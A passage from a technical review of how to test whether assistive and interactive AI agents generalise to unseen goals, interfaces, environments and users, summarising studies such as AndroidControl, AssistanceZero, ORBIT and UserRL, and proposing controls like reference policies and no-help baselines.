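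An unseen service isn't necessarily an unseen kind of goal. *SGD-QA* (2021) points out that seen and unseen services can share fields and functions. A new restaurant service may ask for a city, a time and a number of guests, just as the old one did. *Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2020) therefore divides the test into services seen in training, new services in a familiar domain such as restaurants, and services whose whole domain is new. An extension called SGD-X, which *Span-Selective Linear Attention Transformers for Effective and Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) uses, supplies five rewordings of every schema, each further from the original style than the last. Together they make a graded set:

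| Test | Kind of goal | Service description |
|---|---|---|
| Seen service | familiar | familiar |
| Seen service, reworded schema | familiar | new wording only |
| New service, familiar domain | mostly familiar | new |
| New service, new domain | new | new |

The second row is especially useful because the user's goal and the conversation stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the wording of the description. If an assistant loses 15 points on that row and 18 on new services in a familiar domain, its developers should improve how it interprets descriptions before they collect more goals.

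The last row provides the weakest evidence in the set. *Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* tested how well models phrase replies, and it had only 10 test items from entirely new domains. One model scored higher on these than on new services in familiar domains, but 10 items are too few to show that new domains are easier.

The models in these studies are mostly old, but the design fits current agents well. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) connects the design to the Model Context Protocol, which many developers now use to give language models written descriptions of outside tools. The same four tests would work with tools in place of services.

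### Unseen tasks, apps and app categories

Phone apps are less tidy, because their screens come without a schema. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, collected 15,283 demonstrations of people doing everyday tasks in 833 Android apps. They call the dataset AndroidControl. Each demonstration has an instruction for the whole task, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings at six, and one for each step, such as "set the hours to 6". The researchers trained PaLM 2S, a language model of the time, on up to 13,604 demonstrations. They tested it on a random split and on tasks, apps and categories of app that they had withheld. The score is the share of single steps that the agent gets right:

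| Instruction | Demonstrations | Random split | Unseen tasks | Unseen apps | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| Whole task | 13,604 | 70.8% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Each step | 1,000 | 72.3% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Each step | 13,604 | 83.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% |

The accuracies are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. When the agent was trained on all the demonstrations, its accuracy averaged about 12 points lower outside the random split if it had only the instruction for the whole task, and about 6 points lower if it also had one for each step. An agent with step-by-step instructions mainly has to find the right button, so its 6-point loss roughly measures the effect of unfamiliar screens. The additional loss without those instructions suggests that planning a task in an unfamiliar app is a separate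 difficulty.

More training widened the gap, from 6.6 to 12.3 points for whole tasks, although average accuracy on the three withheld splits rose from 51.0% to 58.5%.

The three withheld splits don't work as a graded set, because they overlap and their scores lie within about 2 points of one another. Li and colleagues explain that the episodes with unseen categories also belong to the other two splits. Their published counts don't quite fit this, because there are 700 episodes with unseen categories and only 631 with unseen apps. Training also covers 39 of the 40 categories, so only one should be unseen, but the test lists four. The splits can't show whether new tasks or new apps lowered the scores, because new tasks in familiar apps aren't scored separately.

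Li and colleagues also estimated how many demonstrations a reliable agent would need. If a task has five steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, completing 95% of tasks requires

$$p^5 = 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.99.$$

Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. By extending the lines, the researchers estimated that 99% accuracy would take 2 million demonstrations for tasks like those in training and 150 million for the withheld splits. They concluded that more demonstrations alone may not be enough for unfamiliar tasks.

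The conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate of 150 million demonstrations depends heavily on which rows of the table are used. A line through only the two whole-task rows reaches 99% at about 4 million demonstrations on the random split, roughly double the original estimate, and at about 18 billion on the withheld splits, more than a hundred times the original. The calculation also assumes that an agent never recovers from a wrong step, and the scoring gives no credit for reaching the same result by a different route.

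Papers such as *SE-GA* (2026) still use AndroidControl as an out-of-domain test. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) instead trains the agent on it and tests on AndroidWorld, a separate set of phone tasks. The two datasets cover similar types of task, but almost all of the apps in AndroidWorld are new to the agent, and the goals in AndroidWorld are short commands rather than the wordy descriptions used in AndroidControl. If an agent does worse on AndroidWorld, the cause could be the apps, the mix of goals or the phrasing.

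### Training in one environment and testing in another

The widest change is to a different environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a change of difficulty within one environment. They trained language models by reinforcement learning in five text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game), ALFWorld, and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The agents receive their goals as text. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over eight attempts at each task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

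First the researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones and trained on one group at a time. These are the scores on the hard tasks:

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

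Training on easy tasks produced over 90% of the gain from training on hard ones in WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, but about 64% in SearchQA.

A task counts as hard here if the untrained model scored low on it. A model can score low for reasons that have little to do with the goal, such as not knowing how the shop's search box works, and it can learn this from easy tasks too. The result shows that training taught the agents something about each environment that helped them on tasks well beyond the ones they trained on. It doesn't show that they can handle longer goals or new kinds of goal.

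Then the researchers tested each trained agent in all five environments:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
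| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The average gain was about 41 points in the environment an agent had trained in and about 3 points in other environments. The 20 transfers to another environment varied widely, from a gain of 18.5 points to a loss of 18.3, with 15 gains and five losses. BabyAI scores improved whichever environment the agent had trained in, while SearchQA scores hardly changed.

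The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. Answering questions and buying products are different goals, but both involve a search box. Xi and colleagues show an example in which the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the box and gets irrelevant products. The agent trained on SearchQA applies the way it learned to use a search interface, searching for the key details and picking the right item.

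The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step. They think the agent came to depend on the list during training and reasoned less well over many steps, so it failed to choose valid actions in environments without one.

Some of their other results support this. Training on BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, and training on it after ALFWorld cut it from 34.3 to 25.7. But TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list the available actions either, and the agent trained on BabyAI did slightly better in both than the untrained model. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model improved from 15.3 to 28.4 in WebShop after training on BabyAI. Dependence on the list may explain some of these results, but it can't explain all of them. A direct test would be to train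 a copy of the agent in BabyAI with the list removed, which changes one part of the interface and keeps the goals the same.

The order of training also matters. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft. An agent trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Neither had trained in TextCraft, so a result on an unseen environment can depend heavily on training details other than which goals the researchers withheld.

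The study suggests that familiarity with the interface accounts for much of what these agents gain from training. It can't prove this, because the environments also differ in their goals, the knowledge they require and the feedback they give.

### Recovering from mistakes

An agent in an unfamiliar interface will make mistakes, so it matters how well it recovers. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, scoring the next action each version took in the same situations. The trained model chose better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake, a small game of crossing a frozen lake, and in 46.8% in a programming task. On average, its single actions were no better than the untrained model's, although it completed more tasks.

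The difference appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the trained model chose better in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake and 67.3% in programming. From those positions, it finished 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, against 38.6% for the untrained model, and the figures for programming were 38.5% and 22.9%. With a tight limit on turns, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the untrained model did better.

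Zhu and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar environments, but their result suggests that transfer is so uneven partly because recovery from errors depends on feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, which Xi and colleagues think is partly why agents trained elsewhere do poorly there. An error message that named the missing step would give the same agent more information to act on.

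The turn limit is therefore part of the test. Xi and colleagues allowed 20 turns in every environment during testing, but the training limits ranged from 5 in SearchQA to 30 in ALFWorld. A generous limit favours agents that make mistakes and recover. That may be acceptable for a web search, but a toolbar user sees every wrong suggestion, and an agent that sends emails can't take them back. For such agents, a test on a new interface should report the number of mistakes as well as the final success rate.

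### Goals that a pretrained model may have met before

Almost all recent agents start from a pretrained language model, and its pretraining data may include goals that the researchers withheld from their own training. For example, an Android app missing from AndroidControl's training split may still have a manual, reviews and support forums on the web. A public dataset's test questions can also end up in the training data of any later model.

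This has happened with SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test in which coding agents fix real software problems. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

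Exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of both effects. The two faults can also combine. If a test accepts only one of several correct fixes, a model that has seen that fix has an advantage over a model that programs better but hasn't seen it.

Comparing the agent with its own base model on the same goals shows how much the agent's training added, because both have had the same pretraining. The agent that Xi and colleagues trained on WebShop scored 79.2 in BabyAI, an environment it had not trained in, but the base model scored 67.0, so training on WebShop added only about 12 points. Yan and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their agent was trained only to click through artificial screens, yet it handled 92% of the typing steps in a sample from real programs. They take this as a sign of emergent generalisation, but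 the base model may already have been good at typing.

The gain over the base model shows what the extra training contributed, but not whether the goals were new. A short period of training can teach a model the expected answer format, which makes it easier for the model to produce answers it had already memorised.

Newly written goals deal with memorised answers more directly. The writers should change more than the wording, because a paraphrase of a well-known problem has the same solution. A stricter test also invents the interface. Yan and colleagues gave uncommon icons random names so that prior knowledge would not help, and GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model of 2024, reached the target page in under 2% of interactive attempts. Such tests are less realistic, however. In a real program, a picture of a printer usually means "print", and an agent that uses this knowledge is helping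 its user. A score on invented icons will understate how well such an agent copes with ordinary software.

The last option is to use goals that arose after all of the model's training ended, including any fine-tuning, such as software faults that people reported the following month. The agent must not be able to look up the solution on the web during the test. New goals may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old set. To help tell these explanations apart, developers can compare models trained before the old goals were published with models trained afterwards. If both groups do equally well on the new goals, but the later models do much better on the old ones, exposure to the old goals is the more likely explanation. Developers need fresh goals for each generation of models, because later models may have been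 trained on the previous set.

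## New goals pursued by new users

An agent that has to infer hidden goals learns during training which actions tend to go with which goals. It can therefore infer the wrong goal for a user with different habits, even if that goal appeared often in training.

In the drawing program, suppose posters and seating plans are equally common in training. The simulated user clicks the rectangle tool 80% of the time when making a poster, because it draws the border first, but only 20% of the time when making a seating plan, because it usually types the guests' names first. A new user making a seating plan draws all the tables before typing any names. Each of her rectangle clicks multiplies the odds of a poster by four, so after three clicks the toolbar estimates a 98.5% probability that she is making a poster. It makes this error even though its training included many seating plans, because the simulated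 user usually made them in a different order.

More clicks won't necessarily correct the mistake. Let $p$ be the distribution of a new user's actions when her goal is $\theta$, and let $\hat\pi_\theta$ be the behaviour that the agent has learned to expect from someone with that goal. If the screen's effect on behaviour is ignored, each action changes the log odds of $\theta$ against a rival goal $\theta'$ by an average of

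$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a)}{\hat\pi_{\theta'}(a)}\right] = D(p \,\|\, \hat\pi_{\theta'}) - D(p \,\|\, \hat\pi_{\theta}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. The belief moves towards the true goal only if the new user behaves more like a training user with that goal than like a training user with the rival goal. She doesn't have to behave exactly like the training user, and small differences in habits usually just slow the inference down. But if she resembles the wrong training user, further clicks make the agent more confident of the wrong goal.

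### Goals crossed with users

A test can vary the goal and the user separately:

| | User from training | New user |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal from training** | how well the agent learned its training task | whether it can interpret someone else's behaviour |
| **Unseen goal** | whether it can infer and help with new goals when the behaviour is familiar | how it performs when both are new, as in most real use |

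The test for new goals and new users has the same design as the earlier one for goals and interfaces. The loss when both the goal and the user are new can again exceed the sum of the losses when only one of them is new.

Published studies usually leave some of these cells empty. Tests in simulation tend to use unseen goals with the simulated user from training. Studies with people often test only unseen goals or only familiar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues gave their participants only unseen houses to build, while Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave theirs only familiar goals. If an agent helps people with unseen goals less than it helped the simulated user, researchers can't tell how much of the drop comes from the change of user unless they also test people on some training goals. Adding those goals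 would add little to the cost of a study, since the participants are already there.

New users also bring their own sampling error. If $U$ people each pursue $m$ different goals, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{U} + \frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}{Um},$$

where $\sigma_u$, $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations between users, between goals and between repeated episodes. Suppose a toolbar's success rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 12 people, the number in Langerak and colleagues' study of their toolbar, the 95% margin can't fall below about 8.5 points however many drawings each person makes. A thousand episodes with one simulated user are still a sample of one user.

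### A building assistant and 10^400 possible goals

In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, each goal is a structure in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with ten types of block including air. More than $10^{400}$ structures are possible. The goals used in the study are houses from an earlier research team, which had asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit, split the houses into training and test sets, and scored each assistant over 1,000 episodes with test houses. The simulated builder, which imitates recorded human play, was the same in training and testing.

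| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Even the best version of PPO helped little, although the researchers rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself and gave it extra training signals for placing the right type of block. They think PPO struggles because it has to learn both to predict the house and to act on that prediction from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing.

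AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing moves. Its network uses the episode's history to predict which type of block belongs in each cell and what the builder will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. In a smaller comparison, the full assistant built 25.2% of the house, but a version without memory of earlier steps built −0.6%, meaning it did slightly more damage than good. The memoryless version could still see the unfinished house and who had last changed each block. This suggests that the assistant's success depends on following the builder's actions over time, not just on adding blocks that most houses have.

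This is strong same-distribution evidence, because the goals were hidden, the test was large, and no assistant could have memorised the test houses. But the test is less varied than the figure of $10^{400}$ suggests, because all the goals are houses, and most houses have floors, walls and roofs. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant can dig a foundation with very little knowledge of the goal, but needs specific information for the final decorations. The average score doesn't show how well the assistant did on each of these tasks, or how it would handle bridges or a style of house that the researchers had kept out of training.

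### Other builders, simulated and real

Laidlaw and colleagues also varied the user by making eight simulated builders, which they compared with people. Two of these builders were trained with reinforcement learning to build as much as possible. Three imitated people, using 18 recorded episodes from five participants, and the other three combined imitation with planning. The table shows one builder of each kind. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a builder predicts people's moves, so lower is better.

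| Builder | Cross-entropy | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The builder trained for reward is much faster than real people and predicts their moves badly. The imitator predicts individual moves best, but its small errors accumulate and make it much slower than people. Adding planning to the imitator brings its speed close to theirs and makes its predictions only slightly worse. A developer who checked only speed or only prediction could easily choose a poor stand-in for people.

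The researchers then trained an assistant with each builder and tested it with all eight, for 100 episodes per pair. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising builders did worst, and those trained with the planning imitators generally did best. For the rest of the study, they used the assistant trained with the builder in the third row. With that builder, the assistant cut actions per house from 245 to 179 and slightly raised the share completed, from 90.0% to 92.6%.

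Sixteen people tested AssistanceZero, each with a different test house to build. Participants built their house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Several noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

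This result covers the hardest case, new goals with new users, and is more convincing than further simulated episodes would be. Because each participant built the same house under every condition, differences between houses don't explain the benefit. But the participants followed a transparent blueprint of somebody else's house, which they had already built once. A person designing her own house might hesitate, experiment and change her mind, which would make the final result harder to infer from her actions. No participant built a house from the training set, so the study can't show whether the assistant helps people less with unseen houses than with those it was trained on.

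### Familiar goals and unfamiliar users

Gao and colleagues come close to isolating the user's effect. Their system, ORBIT, lets people steer a point on a screen with their eyes. It moves the point based on 128 numbers computed from a webcam image. The target is always one of four corners, but the system's input doesn't specify which.

The researchers first trained ORBIT on 1,200 episodes from one person, the paper's first author. Twelve other people then used it for 200 episodes each, while it continued to learn from whether each episode succeeded. They also spent 100 episodes with a simple interface that moved the point in the direction of their gaze. On average, ORBIT overtook the simple interface after 100 episodes, or about half an hour. When the first author used ORBIT again, it overtook the simple interface in fewer than 20 episodes and eventually succeeded every time.

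The possible targets were the same for everyone, so unfamiliar goals can't explain the difference. Among the 12 participants, those whose gaze signals were closer to the first author's also tended to gain more from ORBIT. This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the first author had far more practice. Some of the advantage may come from the first author's knowledge of the system rather than the system's fit to the first author. Still, the result shows why a success rate on familiar goals should be reported with whose goals they were and when it was measured, since new users had a worse interface at first.

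Even when an agent doesn't have to infer the goal, its performance depends on the user. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. Both players know the task. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored highly with those copies but much worse with a model of human play. Agents trained with a human model did better with it. A study with real people found the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with copies had adapted to partners who played as they did, and people often played differently.

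### New preferences for a coding agent

Language-model agents make goals and users harder to distinguish. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with PPP, a method that rewards it for completing the task, asking questions that take little effort to answer, and respecting the user's preferences. The agent had to find the functions that needed changing to fix software faults. The researchers shortened the fault descriptions from an average of 194 words to 11, and gave the full versions to a simulated user whom the agent could question.

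The researchers wrote 20 preferences, trained the agent on 12 and withheld eight. The training preferences included short questions, one question at a time, multiple-choice questions and no questions at all. The withheld ones required questions in Italian, in at least five languages, in capital letters, without commas, in JSON (a data format), with a joke, with a code excerpt, or in exactly three sentences. Average compliance with these eight rose during training. Without the reward for respecting preferences, average compliance eventually fell, and compliance with the JSON preference dropped from about 100% to 30%.

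All eight preferences concern how the agent words its questions, not what the user wants built, so they are closer to new users than to new goals. The agent also does not seem to have to infer them, because the reward refers to the user's "stated preference", and an agent could hardly have used JSON nearly every time without being told to. The result shows that the training improved the agent's ability to follow unfamiliar instructions about its questions, and that training for task success alone can damage this ability. It provides little evidence about whether the agent can discover an unstated preference.

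Sun and colleagues also replaced the simulated user, training the agent with GPT-5-Nano, a small language model, and testing it with four others. The agent scored 56.3 for finding the right functions with the original user and between 54.7 and 58.1 with the others. This is good evidence that the agent had not adapted narrowly to one simulator, because the score comes from comparing the agent's answer with the correct list of functions. The share of sessions with only low-effort questions varied more, from 74.9% to 89.5%. That figure is harder to interpret because the simulated user also judges how much effort each question takes, so replacing the user changes the marking too.

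In the last test, the agent had to make complete repairs, although it had trained only on finding functions. On 100 faults with shortened descriptions, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. With the full descriptions, the rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. The training therefore seems to have improved the agent's ability to get missing information more than its ability to repair code.

### Whole environments held out

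In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments, each with a simulated user, and trained on five, withholding entire types of interaction. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's scores before training and after training with the reward scheme that worked best overall. Each environment has its own scale.

| Environment | User's part | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
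| TravelGym | has travel preferences to satisfy | yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TurtleGym | knows the hidden twist in a story | yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| FunctionGym | knows a rule for a set of numbers | yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| TauGym | wants a task done with software tools | yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| PersuadeGym | holds an opposing opinion | yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| IntentionGym | has a vague request with unstated details | no | 1.74 | 1.81 |
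| TelepathyGym | is thinking of something the agent must guess | no | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| SearchGym | asks a general question | no | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The gains are much smaller in the three withheld environments. In TelepathyGym, the trained model guessed only five more puzzles correctly out of 41. When the researchers trained the same model with three other reward schemes, it guessed 26, 19 and 20 correctly, compared with 20 before training. In IntentionGym, all three of those versions scored below the untrained model, though not always by much. The experiment gives good evidence of learning on new goals within the five training environments, but only weak evidence of transfer to new kinds of interaction.

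The simulated user in the test was also not entirely new to the agents. Qian and colleagues first fine-tuned the agents on up to 1,000 conversations from each training environment in which GPT-4o played the user. The agents then practised with Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, during reinforcement learning, and were tested with GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that training with a cheaper simulated user transfers to a stronger one, but the agents had already learned from GPT-4o's way of answering. To test transfer between users properly, the researchers would have to keep the test user out of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

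Agents trained with GPT-4o as the user throughout reinforcement learning generally scored higher. This may be because the training and test users matched, or because training with GPT-4o prepares agents better for any user. Testing both sets of agents with a third simulated user would help separate these explanations.

### How simulated users differ from people

Qian and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o with people in two environments, and the scores went up. In TelepathyGym, the 4-billion-parameter agent went from 25 correct guesses out of 41 to 32, and a larger one went from 23 to 32. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the puzzle as a joint game and offered hints, such as that an event was in the past but not very long ago. A new user can therefore make a hidden goal easier to infer. However, the comparison covers only trained agents, and such hints would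 probably have helped an untrained one too, so it shows that the agents can work with people but not that training made them able to.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, people were more demanding than the simulated user in at least one respect. Thirty-three participants with programming experience took part in 300 sessions, 100 with each of three agents. On average, they gave the PPP agent an overall rating of 3.75, the same model before PPP training 3.45, and GPT-5 3.79. The trained agent solved 71% of the problems and the untrained one 70%, so the trained agent's higher rating probably reflects better communication.

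The PPP agent had learned in simulation to ask almost no high-effort questions, but with people it asked more of them than either of the other agents did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator counting a question as easy if the full description contains the answer. A language model can find that answer immediately, but a person may have to reread a long technical report. Participants also complained that the agent sometimes went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

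Some simulated users are deliberately made easy for the agent to deal with. Chuang and colleagues wrote three personas for their shopping and account scenarios, called "power", "ambiguous" and "confused". They used the power user for their main results so that most failures would be the agent's fault. This makes sense for comparing agents, but the resulting success rates apply to unusually competent customers. With the harder personas, the simulator made more mistakes and invented more facts, so a lower score with a confused user may partly reflect poor simulation. Their scoring helps with this by recording whether the user or the agent caused each failure.

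Some of these differences make scores with simulated users too high and others make them too low, so developers can't predict how the agent will do with people by subtracting a fixed amount. They could instead run a small study with people on some of the same goals and compare how simulated users and people behave. For the toolbar, useful comparisons would include the order in which people set the attributes, how often they undo a choice, and how often they ignore a correct suggestion.

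### Goals that change during use

All of these tests keep the user's goal fixed within an episode. Langerak and colleagues say that one limitation of their toolbar is handling goals that change during use. The risk for an agent that infers goals is that it will keep relying on evidence from before the goal changed.

Suppose the user of the drawing program starts with a poster, like the user in training. After five rectangle clicks, the odds that she is making a poster are 1,024 to 1. If she then decides to make a seating plan instead and starts typing names, an agent that assumes a fixed goal needs five text clicks to get back to even odds. After ten rectangle clicks, it would need ten, so the agent takes longer to detect the change the longer she has worked on the poster.

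An agent can avoid this by allowing for a small probability $h$ of a change before each action. With two possible goals, it adjusts its belief $b$ in the first one to

$$b' = (1-h)\,b + h\,(1-b)$$

and then updates $b'$ on the next click as usual. With $h = 0.05$, its belief in the poster never rises above about 98.3%, and two text clicks are enough to make a seating plan the more likely goal. The disadvantage is that it reacts more strongly to an occasional odd click from someone who hasn't changed her mind.

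Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested changes between episodes. In their simulated household task, the user picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the user moves it if the place is wrong. The preference to be inferred is a table $\theta$ with a score for each object in each location. A large network that has trained on 1,000 simulated preferences makes the first estimate of this table. After each correction, a much simpler rule updates it:

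$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\left[\phi(o)\,\phi(l_{\text{robot}})^\top - \phi(o)\,\phi(l_{\text{user}})^\top\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is a one-hot code for the object $o$ or a location $l$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the robot puts a cup on the top shelf and the user moves it to the bottom shelf, the cup's score for the top shelf falls by $\alpha$ and its score for the bottom shelf rises by $\alpha$. With 25 objects and 25 locations, an update takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 400 million for retraining the large network.

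The test used 100 preferences that were absent from training. Before any of these updates, Newman and colleagues' method placed 77.1% of objects correctly with five objects and five locations, and 41.2% with 25 of each. In the experiment on changing goals, the simulated user switched to another random preference after ten of the 20 episodes without telling the robot. Accuracy fell for every method. Newman and colleagues' method lost the least, but the retrained network recovered faster in the largest setting. Newman and colleagues attribute this to the network making better use of the larger amount of data. The simple rule's form may also contribute, since correcting the cup does not affect the plates.

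An average over all 20 episodes would have hidden much of this. The size of the drop and the speed of recovery are separate results, and a user may care more about one than the other. The experiment is easier than real use in that the simulated user corrects every mistake and changes her preference only between episodes, but harder in that people seldom replace all their preferences at once.

A test for goal changes within an episode could have the simulated user switch goals at a random step in half of the episodes, and count the actions until the agent's help suits the new goal. In the other episodes, the user would make one or two uncharacteristic choices but keep the same goal. An agent that drops its old estimate of the goal after any surprise would do well in the episodes with a switch and badly in the others.

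## Controls and rules for reading a held-out result

When a toolbar does worse on withheld goals than on training goals, the withheld goals may be unfamiliar to it or just harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data, includes a similar problem in finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Suppose the training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out. A model could therefore score lower on the North American photographs even if it had trained only on photographs from North America.

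### The reference policy and the no-help baseline

To separate the two explanations, researchers can keep the test goals fixed and change the training. They train a second agent, called a reference policy, by the same method but with the withheld goals included. In *WILDS*, a wheat detector scored 63.3% when its training photographs included some from the test countries and 49.6% when they did not. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, so difficulty alone can't explain the 13.7-point gap. The *WILDS* researchers typically replaced training examples instead of adding to them, because a larger training set might have raised the score by itself.

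The second control is a no-help baseline, which shows how users do without the agent. Langerak and colleagues used a static toolbar that gives each attribute its own page and a "Next" button to move between them. In their study, 12 participants averaged 6.19 clicks per character with the static toolbar and 4.23 with the adaptive one.

Their test on unseen goals did not include this comparison. Its score was the share of episodes the simulated user completed. In their main experiment, the simulated user also learned to complete every episode with the static toolbar, so a high completion rate doesn't show that the adaptive toolbar saved clicks on unseen goals. The average also covered all 243 goals, including those used in training, which would make any drop on the unseen goals look smaller.

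### A worked example

Suppose the developers of the game-character toolbar withhold the 27 characters with blue shoes and a pink backpack. They also withhold 43 of the other 216 at random, which leaves 173 for training. They train a reference policy for the same number of episodes with the 27 characters included. The results below are invented, but on a similar scale to those in the study with people.

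| Toolbar | Clicks on the 43 random goals | Clicks on the 27 goals with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Trained policy | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Reference policy | – | 4.4 |

The random goals don't need a reference policy because they should be about as hard as the training goals. The trained policy takes 1.3 more clicks on the held-out pair than on the random goals. The reference policy takes 4.4 clicks on the pair, so the pair's difficulty explains only about 0.1 clicks of the increase. The other 1.2 clicks come from leaving the pair out of training.

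The share of benefit retained compares the help that the policy gives with the help that the reference policy gives:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{baseline cost} - \text{policy cost}}{\text{baseline cost} - \text{reference cost}} = \frac{6.2 - 5.6}{6.2 - 4.4} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

So the toolbar provides a third of the benefit it could have provided if its training had included these goals. Some of the loss may occur because the toolbar, unlike the reference policy, wrongly learns that blue shoes and a pink backpack never go together.

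Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Policy's clicks on the pair | Reference policy's clicks on the pair | Share retained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.4 | 94% | the policy copes with the new pair |
| 5.6 | 5.5 | 86% | the goals are hard for this training method, even when familiar |
| 6.8 | 4.4 | −33% | the policy makes users slower than the static toolbar does |

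In the second row, the policy needs 5.6 clicks, as in the original example, but more varied training goals would barely help. The developers could test the hand-written rule that crosses off finished attributes to see whether any toolbar can do better. If that rule needs only 4.4 clicks, the problem is the training method.

An agent can therefore have a high share while helping very little, so developers should report the clicks as well. The share is also unreliable when the reference policy barely improves on the baseline. An error of 0.1 in the policy's click count moves the share by about 6 percentage points in the original example and by 14 in the second row. The share would mean almost nothing if it were calculated from completion time instead of clicks, because the denominator would be close to zero. Langerak and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time, which averaged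 12.76 seconds with their toolbar and 12.6 with the static one. They suggest that people benefited from the static toolbar's fixed order.

The reference policy may have memorised the 27 test characters, which would give it an advantage that the formula ignores. The developers can remove this advantage by training one reference policy on half of the 27 and testing it on the other half, then training a second with the halves swapped. Each reference policy would then have trained on the pair but not on the exact characters in its test.

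### When a test starts to guide design

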